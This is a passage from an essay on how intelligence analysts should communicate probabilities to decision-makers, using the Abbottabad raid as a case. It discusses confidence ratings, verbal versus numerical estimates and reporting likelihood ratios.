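The later estimates in every row must average 70 per cent, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it.

The rows differ in what the president would gain by waiting. Suppose he would order the raid at any probability above 55 per cent. With nothing more to collect, waiting could not change his decision and would only give bin Laden time to notice the surveillance. Waiting for possible proof would prevent 15 raids on the wrong house in every 100. Waiting for small changes in the probability would also prevent 15, but would make him call off ten raids that would have found bin Laden.

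The president cannot learn from a low confidence rating for the present evidence how much the estimate is likely to change. By April 2011 the agencies had tried nearly every means of learning about the Abbottabad compound, so their estimate could be unlikely to move even if their confidence was low. Thin evidence also does not make an estimate more sensitive to the next report. An independent item with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 70 per cent to 87.5 per cent, whether the original estimate rests on one report or fifty. How much the estimate is likely to change depends on how much diagnostic evidence is still to come. British guidance partly addresses this, since the rating can also indicate how susceptible a judgment is to change.

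In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (2026), Alexander Jackisch, of the methodology lab at Germany's foreign intelligence service, instead uses confidence to determine how far an analyst may depart from the base rate. For example, if such events happen 10 per cent of the time and the analyst's own view is 50 per cent, moderate confidence might justify an answer of 30 per cent. The policymaker then gets a single probability. The rule resembles the CIA's 1967 discount for doubtful sources, and it would count the same doubt twice if the analyst had already allowed for weak sources in reaching 50 per cent.

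### Objections to numbers

The British government prefers words to numbers for the usual reason, that a figure such as 55 per cent looks too precise for a judgment that does not rest on quantitative data. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a scale of seven phrases with fixed ranges is effectively a set of seven numbers. Someone deciding what to do today should treat "between 40 and 80 per cent" as 60 unless part of the range is more plausible than the rest.

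Their reply holds for one event, but not always for several. Suppose two raids each have either a 40 or an 80 per cent chance of success, depending on the same unknown fact, and both values are equally likely. The chance that both raids succeed is 40 per cent. A planner who knew only the average of 60 would calculate 36 per cent. The range therefore adds some information, though an analyst can give it in a sentence after the number.

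Experiments provide strong evidence against using undefined probability words, because readers of US intelligence reports tended to interpret them to fit their own opinions. Words also did not make the officials in Friedman's survey any less overconfident. This evidence supports defining the words or adding numbers. It does not show that officials make better decisions when they have numbers, and the Israeli director-general's reaction is a reason to doubt that they do.

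Analysts may also fear blame. If they write "10 per cent" and the event happens, critics will quote the figure, whereas "cannot be ruled out" is hard to call wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider such hedging a semantic trick, because a vague phrase still implies a probability. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst's best protection is a record of many scored forecasts, which most agencies do not keep.

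Analysts can also manipulate numerical estimates. If an office averages four analysts' figures, one of them can raise the average by five points by adding 20 points to their own. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the team leader's 95 per cent may have been an attempt to sway the president. They want colleagues to judge one another's credibility before the estimate leaves the agency, since analysts know better than a president who exaggerates.

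### Final odds or the weight of the evidence

Zlotnick's idea was to tell policymakers only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. Many forensic scientists recommend a similar approach for courts, in which the expert reports a likelihood ratio and the judge or juror multiplies it by their own prior odds.

Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object that multiplying one person's prior odds by another's likelihood ratio is not Bayesian reasoning. They argue that a reader should treat the expert's statement as a new item of evidence. For example, an analyst reports that the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. If the reader thinks this analyst would report such a high figure before 50 per cent of attacks but also in 10 per cent of quiet periods, the report has a likelihood ratio of 5 for the reader. Starting odds of 1 to 10 then become 1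 to 2, instead of the even odds that multiplying by ten would give.

Few officials will do this calculation, and those who must act quickly need a final probability. But that number alone doesn't show the analyst's starting assumptions, which may have been the main point of disagreement over Cuba. An analyst could give both in one sentence: "We put the chance of missiles at 9 per cent in January, the evidence since then has multiplied the odds by ten, and we now put it at 50 per cent." A reader who thought missiles far less likely in January can then ask why the analyst started so much higher.

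ICD 203 already requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, and whether new information or different reasoning changed it, so adding the three figures would be a small step. Lund and Iyer would also want the reader to know how the expert's past statements had turned out. Without that record, a reader can only guess whether to treat a reported tenfold shift as a ratio of 10, 5 or 1.
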